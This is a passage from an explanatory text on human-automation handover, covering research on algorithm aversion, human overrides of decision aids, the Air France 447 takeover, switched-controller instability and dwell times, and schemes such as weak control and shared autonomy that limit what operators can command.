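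High expectations may make people less forgiving of a program's errors, because someone who expects near perfection is soon disappointed. Before starting, students expected the program to make about 14 errors in 200 photographs and another person to make about 46.

This fits *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports the best-known experiments on the subject. In several of them, participants and a statistical model both predicted how well business students had done, using information from the students' applications. Some participants first saw how the model's forecasts compared with the actual results, while others saw this comparison for their own forecasts, for both or for neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

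People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though it was more accurate than they were. This was true even of people who had watched it outperform them. Seeing the model's errors reduced their confidence in it much more than seeing their own errors reduced their confidence in themselves.

People can reasonably think less of a model after it errs, especially if they expected it to be nearly perfect. But they are wrong to judge it against perfection when the alternative is a person who errs more. The loss of trust also depends on having seen the errors. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its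 forecasts, even slightly.

This suggests that an operator's early experience matters a great deal. Someone who sees the automatic unit overfill the tank in their first week may run the pump by hand for years, and will then have few chances to see the unit work well.

### Overrides at work

Field studies can show whether people override good advice when their own work is at stake, but it is hard to find out what would have happened if they had followed it.

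*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants could override a tool's decisions about products. Much as in switched control, the tool's decision stood unless a merchant stepped in. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but they raised profits for products in the growth stage, where the tool had less sales history to learn from and merchants may have had information it lacked.

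In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. But managers who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available hired workers who left sooner.

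Hoffman and colleagues checked whether those managers worked in places where it was hard to keep anyone. They compared the yellow applicants hired as exceptions with green applicants whom the same workplace had passed over and hired later, and the exceptions still left sooner. They also did not find that managers were giving up length of service to get more productive workers.

Overrides are harder to evaluate in bail decisions. A judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial, often with a recommendation from an algorithm that predicts misconduct. If the judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) got around this by relying on courts that assigned cases to judges roughly at random. Lenient judges release some defendants similar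 to those whom strict judges detain, so their cases help show how the detained defendants would have behaved.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic recent events, though the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

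Under the break-even test, random overrides help only if human decisions are better than the system's on average. Counting overrides is a poor way to measure disuse because a minority of them succeed.

More recently, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly varied whether a Wisconsin judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendations. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and following the algorithm alone would have made them less accurate. Overriding the algorithm in that court was therefore not generally disuse. The two results are compatible because the algorithms, courts and measures of a correct decision differed. Together, they mean that nobody can assume an override was a mistake without testing the particular algorithm against the people who use it.

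All three studies that found a loss involved separate decisions with time to think, unlike most takeovers of a running process. The 5.77% figure is therefore good evidence that experienced people make results worse when they override good systems, but it is weak evidence of how large the loss would be in other settings.

### When leaving an aid unused is right

Automation also takes work to set up. Suppose the operator spends 3 minutes entering settings to put the automatic unit back in control, and the unit then saves 20 seconds of work for every minute it runs. It takes 9 minutes to make up the 180 seconds spent on setup, so the unit saves effort only on runs longer than that. For shorter runs, even a perfectly reliable unit is not worth switching on unless it also controls the level better.

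Kirlik developed this argument in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (1991), after an experiment with a surprising result. Crews flew a simulated scout helicopter to search for cargo and enemy craft while typing commands for four other helicopters. When a pilot working alone stopped flying in order to type, the scout coasted to a halt, so Kirlik's team expected pilots to engage the autopilot before typing and take back control afterwards.

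None of the five one-person crews did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one flew almost entirely by hand. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to use the autopilot when typing than when not.

Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while most typing took only 5 to 15. The autopilot was also limited to 75% of the manual top speed and used more fuel. Some commands were urgent, and a delay could mean losing one of the other helicopters.

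Kirlik built a mathematical model to find the best strategy under these conditions. It gives one unit of reward for each second on autopilot and *M* units for each second of manual flight. A typical cycle has 40 seconds without typing and 10 seconds with it. Suppose *M* is 1.4, meaning the pilot flies better than the autopilot.

- A pilot who always flies by hand earns 40 × 1.4 = 56 units in each 50-second cycle, or about 1.1 units a second.
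- A pilot who engages the autopilot for typing earns 10 units more, for a total of 66. If it takes one second to engage and one to disengage, the cycle lasts 52 seconds and the pilot earns about 1.3 units a second.
- If it takes 8 seconds to engage, the cycle lasts 59 seconds. The pilot again earns about 1.1 units a second, so the autopilot brings no benefit.

These figures assume no penalty for delaying the typing. If each second of delay carries a penalty of five units, switching is worthwhile only when the autopilot takes a second or less to engage. If it takes longer, the best policy is to use one mode throughout, manual for pilots who fly better than the autopilot and automatic for the rest. Three of the five crews roughly followed this policy.

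Under the results-based definition, the crew's decision to fly by hand may not have been disuse. The designers had considered how well the autopilot flew but overlooked how long it took to engage relative to the length of the task it was meant to handle.

The argument shows only that leaving the autopilot off could have been sensible, not that it was. Kirlik couldn't measure the penalty for a delay precisely. The best choice in the model also depends on the pilot's skill. Flying by hand can be best if *M* is above 1, and constant use of the autopilot is best if it is below 1. Without a separate measurement of each pilot's skill, almost any consistent choice would look rational.

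Changing the setup time would be a fairer test. Kirlik's model predicts that skilled pilots would start using the autopilot while typing if it took half a second to engage. Pilots who still refused would show the kind of persistence that Lee and Moray found at the pasteurisation plant, where operators kept manual control even though switching to automatic took no extra effort.

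## What goes wrong when control changes hands

Switching control can itself do harm, even when the operator takes over at the right moment. If each switch to HAND at the pumping station adds 1 unit of loss while the operator finds a sensible pump speed, the benefit of catching a failure falls only slightly, from 100 units to 99, but the loss from a needless takeover rises from 2 units to 3. If the float sticks on 1% of nights and the operator catches 82% of those failures, the break-even rate of needless takeovers falls from 41% to 27%.

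In an aircraft or a car, a bad transfer can do far more harm. The person taking over may be out of practice or may not know what the process is doing. The switching itself can also cause problems, even between two controllers that each work well alone.

### Lost skill and stale knowledge

The best-known argument about the person comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper mainly about industrial process plants. The part about manual skill goes as follows:

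- A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. An unpractised one makes it swing back and forth around the target.
- Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when.
- An operator who only monitors automation doesn't use these skills, so someone who was once practised may no longer be.
- A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, and the process then needs unusual actions. The operator therefore needs more skill than usual at a time when they have less.

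At the pumping station, an out-of-practice operator might see the level at 3.4 metres, turn the dial down too far, and then turn it up too far when the level drops to 2.7. Bainbridge also says that such operators have trouble interpreting what they see. The swings could come from a fault in the pump or from the operator's last adjustment, and correcting the swings adds to the workload.

Operators also find it harder to recall how a plant behaves if they rarely use that knowledge, and they acquire it by acting and seeing the results, so Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire.

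Even an expert operator needs time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond to a sudden failure doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

The automation can make this worse by hiding a problem. If a pipe at the pumping station starts to leak, the automatic unit will run the pump faster to hold the level at 3 metres. The operator sees nothing wrong until the pump reaches full speed and the level starts to fall. By then the leak is large, and the operator has to deal with it. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes and to fail obviously.

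Some steps of her argument are better supported than others. She cites studies for the difference between practised and unpractised operators, but gives no source for the claim that skills fade. The 15 to 30 minutes is a working habit, not a measurement of how long operators need. The argument also compares a rusty operator with a practised one, so it doesn't show that a rusty operator will do worse than failing automation.

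Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. That spending can be hard to justify. Suppose the station's operators stay in practice by running the pump by hand one night in 30, at a cost of 2 units each time, or about 0.07 units a night. If the float sticks on 1% of nights, the practice covers its cost once it raises the share of successful rescues by 7 percentage points. If the float sticks on 0.1% of nights, the practice has to raise that share by 67 points. It would then be worthwhile only if each failure caused a much larger loss.

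She mentions a plant where operators switched to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. By her argument, those takeovers may have kept the operators in practice.

Her other remedies depend on how fast the process fails. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. In other cases, operators can gain time with responses so well practised that they need little thought. Simulators help operators practise, but they can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she also recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies.

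### Routine gains and losses after a failure

Later researchers called the combination of lost skill and poor awareness of the process *out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity*. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, looked for it among 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, some students diagnosed and managed the fault alone, while others had one of three aids. The simplest gave a diagnosis, the next also listed what to do, and the most automated carried out the whole response once the student agreed.

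While the aids worked, they improved the students' performance and reduced their workload. When the students had to manage faults without the aids again, problems appeared among those who had used the most automated one.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance once it failed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, compares this pattern to felling trees, where taller trees fall harder.

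The analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means that it always got worse. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after people had to return to manual control. These scores indicate the direction of an effect but not its size, so they can't be used to determine whether the losses outweigh the gains. The gains are also more frequent, because they come every day and the losses occur only when the automation fails.

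The harm after a failure seemed much greater, with an average score of −0.90, when automation chose actions rather than only analysing information. This matters for switched control, where the automation always chooses the actions until someone takes over. But that average comes from only two experiments, both from Manzey's research group, and one of them is the space-capsule study. Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students.

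Professional crews may cope better. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear operators carry out realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator. More automation did not worsen the operators' performance after a failure, and it raised their measured awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. In their earlier reply to Kaber, they had made the stronger claim that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind.

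Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in this experiment, which helped crews work through procedures, kept working while a valve in the plant failed. It would be no surprise if a working aid helped the crew deal with a broken valve. The critics also fault the measure of awareness, because operators had to judge how important various readings were at a given moment but not say what the readings were. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

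The first objection seems decisive for switched control, where the question is what happens when the controller fails. But it only removes evidence against the effect and doesn't show that the effect occurs among professionals. Settling the matter would take an experiment in which licensed crews must take over from failed automation.

### How quickly drivers take over

There is far more data on transfers of control in cars than in power plants, though most of it is about how quickly drivers take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all in simulators. Takeover time runs from the car's request, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

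Average takeover times vary widely. Drivers took 0.87 seconds in an experiment where they had to brake for a bright red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in another where the car gave a 60-second countdown. Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies found an overall average of about 3 seconds. It also gave averages for the most common *time budgets*, the time available before the automation reaches its limit.

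| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

Drivers apparently take longer to take over when they have more time, so takeover time reflects willingness as well as ability. An average of 3 seconds is therefore a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because a driver who could respond in one second may use the other two to look around. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, notes that having more time has generally been associated with slower but better takeovers.

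Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road. Drivers responded faster to requests they could hear or feel than to purely visual ones. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time.

Average takeover times also obscure the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from outliers, and that the analysis covered how quickly drivers took over but not how well. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would have taken 38 seconds. Takeover times tend to vary more in conditions where the average is longer.

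These findings are consistent with Bainbridge's much longer figure of 15 to 30 minutes. Putting a foot on the brake is the start of a takeover, and a driver may do it before understanding why the car issued the alert. Drivers can also see much of what they need through the windscreen, while a plant operator has to piece it together from many readings.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people aboard. Searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in 2011. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used them in its final report to describe the last few minutes of the flight almost second by second.

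Air France 447 was cruising at about 35,000 feet in slight turbulence. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The cause was probably ice crystals in the probes that measure airspeed, according to the BEA findings quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

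When the copilot in the right-hand seat took over, the engines were running normally and the aircraft had just been in level flight, with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. But it was starting to roll to the right, and the left-hand display falsely showed that the airspeed had dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls had also changed from *normal law*, in which computers stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to *alternate law*, which lacks that protection. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

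| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Begins to roll; stall warning sounds briefly twice | Right-hand copilot takes control, pulls the nose up and steers left |
| 11 seconds | Climbing; the nose reaches 11 degrees up within ten seconds | Left-hand copilot reports the loss of speeds and the change to alternate law; right-hand copilot moves the stick from side to side, almost to its limits |
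| 31 seconds | Left-hand speed display works again and reads 223 knots | Left-hand copilot has asked for a descent several times; right-hand copilot has lowered the nose somewhat |
| 46 seconds | Stall warning begins to sound continuously | Crew selects full thrust; right-hand copilot pulls the nose up |
| 1 minute 32 seconds | Stalled and descending | Left-hand copilot takes control; the other takes it back almost at once without announcing it |
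| About 1 minute 37 seconds | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute; stall warning stops within seconds | Captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Recording ends | |

The autopilot was probably unfit to continue without a reliable airspeed, so the takeover was justified, although the pilots did not choose it. The harm came from what they did next, and the BEA listed "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes. If they had left the nose and the thrust roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have kept flying until the speeds came back, which took only 29 seconds on the left-hand display.

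The events fit Bainbridge's argument fairly well. The wide swings of the stick resemble the overcorrection she expected from an unpractised operator, and the crew had seconds to understand a confusing situation. But the right-hand copilot's training record included a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed from the 2008–2009 season. Either that exercise didn't prepare him for what he faced that night, or he didn't recognise the fault as the one he had practised. Both copilots' recorded stall training dated from their qualification on a different aircraft, the A320, in 1998 and 2004.

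The aircraft's signals made recovery harder. When the recorded speeds became invalid during the fall, the stall warning stopped, though the aircraft was still deep in the stall. About half a minute later, the right-hand copilot correctly pushed the nose down. The speeds became valid again and the warning came back. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose had set it off.

### Errors around the switch

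Performance also suffers in transfers much milder than this one. In two experiments with a flight-like tracking task, control passed back and forth between a person and an automatic controller. Tracking error rose considerably for several seconds around each change, even when the automation was taking over. The increase was larger and lasted longer when people had more to do. Spoken announcements and voice commands didn't reliably remove it.

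Part of any fall in performance after a takeover comes from the person now having a harder job, not from the transfer itself. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with people who had that job from the start. *Transition Behavior of Mental Load and Performance When Automation Level Changes*, by Wei and Wieringa, provides data for this comparison. Six students kept a simulated system of 12 linked parts at its set levels, with automatic controllers handling some of the parts. In some sessions, several controllers stopped after nine minutes and the student had to take over. The scores below are out of 10.

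| Minutes | Little automation throughout | Much automation until minute 9, then little |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 7.60 | 8.90 |
| 9 to 12 | 7.67 | 7.06 |
| 15 to 18 | 7.51 | 7.76 |

When the controllers stopped, the average score fell by 1.84 points. About 1.2 points of this drop came from the harder job, since students who did that job throughout scored 7.67 over the same minutes. The other 0.6 points came from the change itself, and that part of the drop had disappeared by the end of the session. In another session, the students lost all the automation at once, and the average score fell from 8.89 to 4.46, then recovered to 6.21.

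These figures are rough because there were only six participants, and the recoveries were not statistically significant. The test was also easy because the students knew beforehand which controllers would stop and when, and had no fault to diagnose. An unexpected failure would probably hurt performance more.

### Mode confusion

An operator can also be wrong about which control mode a system is in, or about what that mode does. This *mode confusion* can lead the operator to take an action that would make sense in a different mode.

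Suppose the operator at the pumping station switches to HAND to test the pump and goes home without switching back. The next operator assumes the selector is on AUTO, so neither the operator nor the automatic unit adjusts the pump, although both are working properly. In the opposite mistake, an operator believes the selector is on HAND when it is on AUTO, turns the dial up to 90%, sees no effect and leaves it there. The next person to select HAND causes a sudden rush of water.

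The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made a similar mistake when they kept plotting positions from a satellite receiver that had switched to dead reckoning. Bainbridge, drawing on work by Enstrom and Rouse, compares such cases to a human team that hasn't settled who does what. The two copilots of Flight 447 had this problem too, when one took control and the other took it back without saying so.

Mode confusion may have contributed to the crash in other ways. In normal law, the flight computers would have limited how far the right-hand copilot could raise the nose. His colleague said that the aircraft was in alternate law, but the recording can't show whether he took this in.

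Another possible factor is the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the autopilot disconnected, but the crew didn't switch the flight director off. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) describes the suspicion that the bars later showed a pitch-up command and the copilot followed it. The flight recorder didn't store what the bars showed, so investigators had to reconstruct it. Even an accurate reconstruction can't establish that he was following them.

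### Switching between two stable controllers

Switching can cause harm even when nobody is confused or out of practice. A controller is *stable* here if the process settles at its target when only that controller is used. Switching between two stable controllers can still be unsafe.

Suppose that two numbers, *x* and *y*, describe how far a process is from its target, and both should be zero. In an aircraft they might be the errors in height and pitch, in suitable units. Under controller A, they change at these rates per second:

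*x*′ = −*x* + 10*y*

*y*′ = −100*x* − *y*

Under controller B, the rates are

*x*′ = −*x* + 100*y*

*y*′ = −10*x* − *y*

The two sets of coefficients are the matrices [−1, 10; −100, −1] and [−1, 100; −10, −1]. Under either controller alone, the process spirals in toward the target. It circles the target about five times a second, and the spiral shrinks by about 63% each second, so both controllers are stable.

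The spirals are stretched, however. Controller A's is √10, or about 3.2, times as tall in the *y* direction as it is wide in the *x* direction, while controller B's is 3.2 times as wide as it is tall. A quarter of a turn takes about 0.05 seconds. If A starts with an error purely in *x*, a quarter turn converts it into an error in *y* that is 3.2 times larger, less about 5% for the shrinking of the spiral. If B takes over at that moment, it converts this into an even larger error in *x*. Switching every 0.05 seconds gives the following:

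| Time | Controller just used | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 seconds | A | 0 | −3.0 |
| 0.10 seconds | B | −9.0 | 0 |
| 0.15 seconds | A | 0 | 27 |
| 0.20 seconds | B | 82 | 0 |

Each pair of switches enlarges the error about ninefold, and after one second the error is more than three billion times its original size. A real machine would break or hit its limits long before then. Each controller would undo the growth if it kept running, but the switch always comes at the worst point of its cycle.

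The timing matters more than the speed of switching. If control changes every 0.1 seconds, each controller completes half a turn and the error shrinks. But someone who follows the plausible rule of handing control to B whenever *x* reaches zero, and back to A whenever *y* reaches zero, will produce the harmful rhythm by accident.

A system is safe under any pattern of switching if a single measure of the error always shrinks, whichever controller is in charge. At the pumping station, if the distance from the target level describes the whole state and both controllers always reduce it, no pattern of switching can make it grow. In the example above, A always reduces 10*x*² + *y*² and B always reduces *x*² + 10*y*², but no single measure shrinks steadily under both.

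The example proves that instability is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs. A person, unlike a fixed set of equations, may notice that the switching is making things worse. Both controllers in the example also let the process oscillate many times before it settles, which good automatic controllers usually avoid. The out-of-practice operator Bainbridge describes is more likely to cause such oscillation.

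### Dwell time and its price

*Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) distinguishes stability under every possible pattern of switching from stability under restricted patterns. A system that some patterns would destabilize may still be stable when switching is restricted. The simplest restriction is a *dwell time*, the minimum time one party must stay in control before the next switch. *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions* (Tanwani, 2022) traces the idea to work by Morse in 1996.

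The dwell time for the example follows from the shape of the spirals. During one stay in control, the stretching can enlarge the error by a factor of at most √10. Over the same stay, which lasts *τ* seconds, the spiral shrinks by a factor of *e*<sup>−*τ*</sup>. The error must be smaller at the end of every stay than at the start if

√10 · *e*<sup>−*τ*</sup> < 1, or *τ* > ln √10 ≈ 1.15 seconds

If the dwell time stays above this limit, the error dies away regardless of when the switches happen. The limit isn't too strict, because switching every 1.14 seconds can still increase the error by about 2% with each pair of switches.

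A person would struggle to switch every 0.05 seconds, but slower processes have the same problem with slower switching. Dividing both matrices by 100 slows the system by a factor of 100. The harmful switching interval is then about 5 seconds, which a nervous operator could easily produce, and the dwell time needed is about 115 seconds.

The dwell time can delay an urgent takeover. If the automation fails just after receiving control, the operator cannot take over for almost the whole dwell time. If the need arises at a random moment during the dwell time, the average wait is half as long. The guarantee also assumes that both controllers are stable. A failed automatic controller may be unstable, and the dwell time then keeps it in control while it makes the process worse.

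The delay matters more in some processes than in others. The water at the pumping station rises only 1.6 centimetres in 115 seconds when a float sticks. A car at motorway speed covers more than 3 kilometres in that time. Flight 447 had climbed, stalled and begun to fall at 10,000 feet a minute within 100 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting.

An *average dwell time*, which Tanwani credits to Hespanha and Morse in 1999, is less rigid. It allows a limited number of quick switches if they are rare enough in the long run. An operator could then take control back immediately in an emergency and would have to wait only after using up the allowance. In the example, the error still dies away if the average is above 1.15 seconds, but each extra quick switch in the allowance can make the worst temporary error up to 3.2 times larger. The designer therefore has to decide how many quick switches to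 allow based on how large a temporary error the process can survive.

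## Limiting what the operator can command

A dwell time limits when control can switch, but an operator who has control can still turn the dial to any setting. Designers can also limit the commands themselves. The automation works out a *permitted set* of commands, and the operator chooses freely within it. A *guard*, the component that decides whether the operator's command or the automation's takes effect, replaces any command outside the set.

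Limiting what the operator can command is milder than taking control away altogether. Its purpose is to create a *bound*, a limit on performance loss that holds, under stated assumptions, for every operator behaviour the scheme allows. The bound has to hold even for a tired, untrained or malicious operator, whereas detection rates and takeover times are averages over the people who took part in an experiment.

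### Weak control

Inoue and Gupta (2018), in *"Weak" Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems*, designed such a scheme for systems like power grids, where a controller depends on people whose priorities it doesn't know. Instead of a single input, their controller issues a *set-valued signal*, a range of acceptable inputs that changes from moment to moment. It works in four steps:

1. The controller calculates a suggested input.
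2. An *expander* widens the suggestion into a set, such as every value within 10% of it.
3. The person picks any value in the set, for any reason.
4. The process receives that value, and so does the controller.

The fourth step stops bad choices from building up. The controller feeds the person's choice into a model of the process and subtracts the predicted output from the measured one. If the model is exact, the difference comes from outside disturbances such as the weather.

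In symbols, *u* is the person's choice, *w* the disturbance, *r* the target and *P* the process, so the output is *y* = *P*(*u*) + *w*. With *K* as the controller's rule, the suggestion is

*v* = *K*(*r* − *y* + *P*(*u*)) = *K*(*r* − *w*)

The choice *u* has dropped out, so past choices can't affect the next suggestion.

In an ordinary feedback system, a bad choice changes the output, which changes the next suggestion, and errors can grow as they travel round the loop. Weak control removes the loop, so influence runs one way, from the disturbance to the suggestion, the choice and the output. Inoue and Gupta prove that if the controller and the process are both stable and the expander keeps the choice close to the suggestion, the whole system is stable for every possible sequence of choices, so a limited disturbance can cause only a limited error.

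A stable process here is one that settles by itself when its input stays constant. Suppose an electric heater warms the small building that houses the station's pumps. If the operator sets the heater slightly too high and leaves it, the room becomes slightly too warm and stays at that temperature, so the heating is stable.

The water level in the tank does not settle on its own. If the operator runs the pump 1% too fast, the level keeps rising until the tank overflows. The controller wouldn't correct this, because its model predicts the rise and subtracts it as the expected result of the operator's choice. A designer could let the operator choose a target level between, say, 2.5 and 3.5 metres and leave the pump speed to the automatic unit, since the level does settle when the unit controls the pump.

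The model also has to be exact, because any error in it lets the person's choices affect later suggestions again. The person must choose quickly compared with the speed of the process, which rules out an operator who sets the dial and leaves it unattended. Inoue and Gupta assume that the choice lies inside the permitted set. A real dial can turn past the limit, so a practical version needs a guard that replaces an invalid choice with, for example, the nearest permitted value.

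### Choosing the size of the set

Suppose one unit of heating warms the pump room by one degree, so the process gain is 1. A cold night would lower the temperature by 10 degrees. The controller's gain is 0.9, so it suggests 9 units of heating, which leaves the room 1 degree below target and 10% of the disturbance uncorrected. Now suppose the operator can choose any setting within 10% of the suggestion.

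| Operator's choice | Heating | Room below target by | Share of disturbance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest permitted | 8.1 units | 1.9 degrees | 19% |
| As suggested | 9.0 units | 1.0 degree | 10% |
| Highest permitted | 9.9 units | 0.1 degrees | 1% |

An operator can nearly double the error without leaving the permitted set. On this night, the operator adds at most 0.9 degrees of error compared with automation alone, or 9% of the disturbance. An operator who turns the heater up does better than the controller would alone.

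In general, if the process gain is *P*, the controller gain is *K* and the operator may deviate by a fraction *δ*, the largest share of the disturbance that can remain is

|1 − *PK*| + *δ*|*PK*|

The second term is proportional to *δ*, so the designer can calculate *δ* from an acceptable error. Inoue and Gupta recommend first designing the controller as though the operator would not deviate, then allowing the largest deviation that keeps the worst case within a chosen margin. If the room may be at most 1.5 degrees too cold on such a night, 0.1 + 0.9*δ* must not exceed 0.15, so the operator can deviate by at most about 5.6%.

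Defining the set as a percentage of the suggested heating has the side effect of giving the operator the most freedom on the coldest nights, when mistakes matter most. On a mild night the controller suggests almost no heating, so the operator has almost no choice.

When a system has several inputs, the operator can have some freedom over them without degrading performance. If the station had two pumps, the operator could divide the work between them in any way that kept the total flow the same, and this would not affect the water level. Inoue and Gupta describe a set of this kind, in which the inputs can vary as long as their sum stays fixed.

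A simulation tested weak control with three inputs and one output, using an optimisation routine in place of real people. Without control, the disturbance would have pushed the output to 3.5. The controller's suggestion would have brought it back to zero. Allowing an error of 0.2 let the simulated person move the first input by up to 0.2 either way, which lowered that person's costs. An algorithm then inferred from the person's choices which combination of inputs they preferred, and reshaped the set of allowed inputs to match. This lowered the costs further without loosening the limit on the output.

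### Executing the nearest good action

Weak control needs a model of the process, but reinforcement learning can work without one. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. It learns to estimate each action's *value*, the total future reward expected after taking it.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used estimates of each action's value to filter the user's commands. At each step, their system discards the actions whose values fall too far below the best, then executes the remaining action most similar to the user's. If the user's action is good enough, the system executes it unchanged.

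The guard permits an action if its shortfall from the best action is at most *α* times the gap between the best and worst actions, where *α* is a tolerance between 0 and 1. An *α* of 0 permits only the best action, while an *α* of 1 lets the user do anything.

Suppose four actions have values of 100, 90, 70 and 0, and *α* is 0.2. The gap between the best and worst actions is 100, so the guard permits the two actions within 20 of the best. If we add a fifth action that would wreck the machine, with a value of −900, the gap grows to 1,000. The guard then permits any action within 200 of the best, including the one worth 0. Because adding one disastrous action loosens the limit on all the others, *α* doesn't set a fixed limit on how much the user can lose.

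In the first user study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players could see the flags but the software couldn't, so it had to work out the landing site from their commands. Reddy and colleagues set *α* to 0.6 by judgement. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the guard than without it. Players and software together landed successfully more often than the software alone, but also crashed more often.

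An earlier test with a simulated pilot who was slow to change actions shows the same trade-off in numbers:

| | Landed successfully | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 15% | 75% |
| Software alone | 3% | 16% |
| Both together | 29% | 19% |

Adding the pilot to the software led to slightly more crashes but far more successful landings, because only the pilot knew where to land.

In the second study, four people flew a real quadrotor (a small drone with four rotors) and had to land it on a pad with its camera facing a particular object. Only they knew which object. The results followed the same pattern, though Reddy and colleagues call this evidence "mainly anecdotal". The study also provides little evidence about limiting commands, because the researchers set *α* to 0 when the user pressed no key and to 1 when the user pressed any key, so the guard never altered a command. This was ordinary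 switched control, with control passing to the user at each key press.

With tolerances between 0 and 1, the executed action may differ from both parties' first choices. If a user steers left with the engine on, the guard might steer left with the engine off. Oh, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Gradient Shared Control*, therefore group the rule with shared-control methods, in which an optimisation determines the final action. Their own method has no permitted set and adjusts the user's command most where the automation's preferred action changes sharply, such as near an obstacle. In a study with 16 people moving a simulated robot arm, it made the task more efficient while leaving users in control. However, it relies on approximations and gives no strict bound.

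### Later versions of the rule

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, object that designers have to tune *α* by hand and can't easily predict its effect. They instead limit how often the software may override the user, with either a fixed budget of interventions or a penalty for each one. They report that, with simulated users, this gave better scores and fewer interventions than the 2018 rule. But a budget restricts the software rather than the operator. Once the software has used up its interventions, every command goes through, and nothing limits the loss from then on.

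*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of permitted sets. Its 1,600 participants each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game on a map of 100 tiles. At each step, the player picked one burning tile to extinguish while the fire could spread from the others. Software trained on the game scored every burning tile on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. It faded out tiles that scored more than a tolerance *ε* below the best, and players could choose only from the rest.

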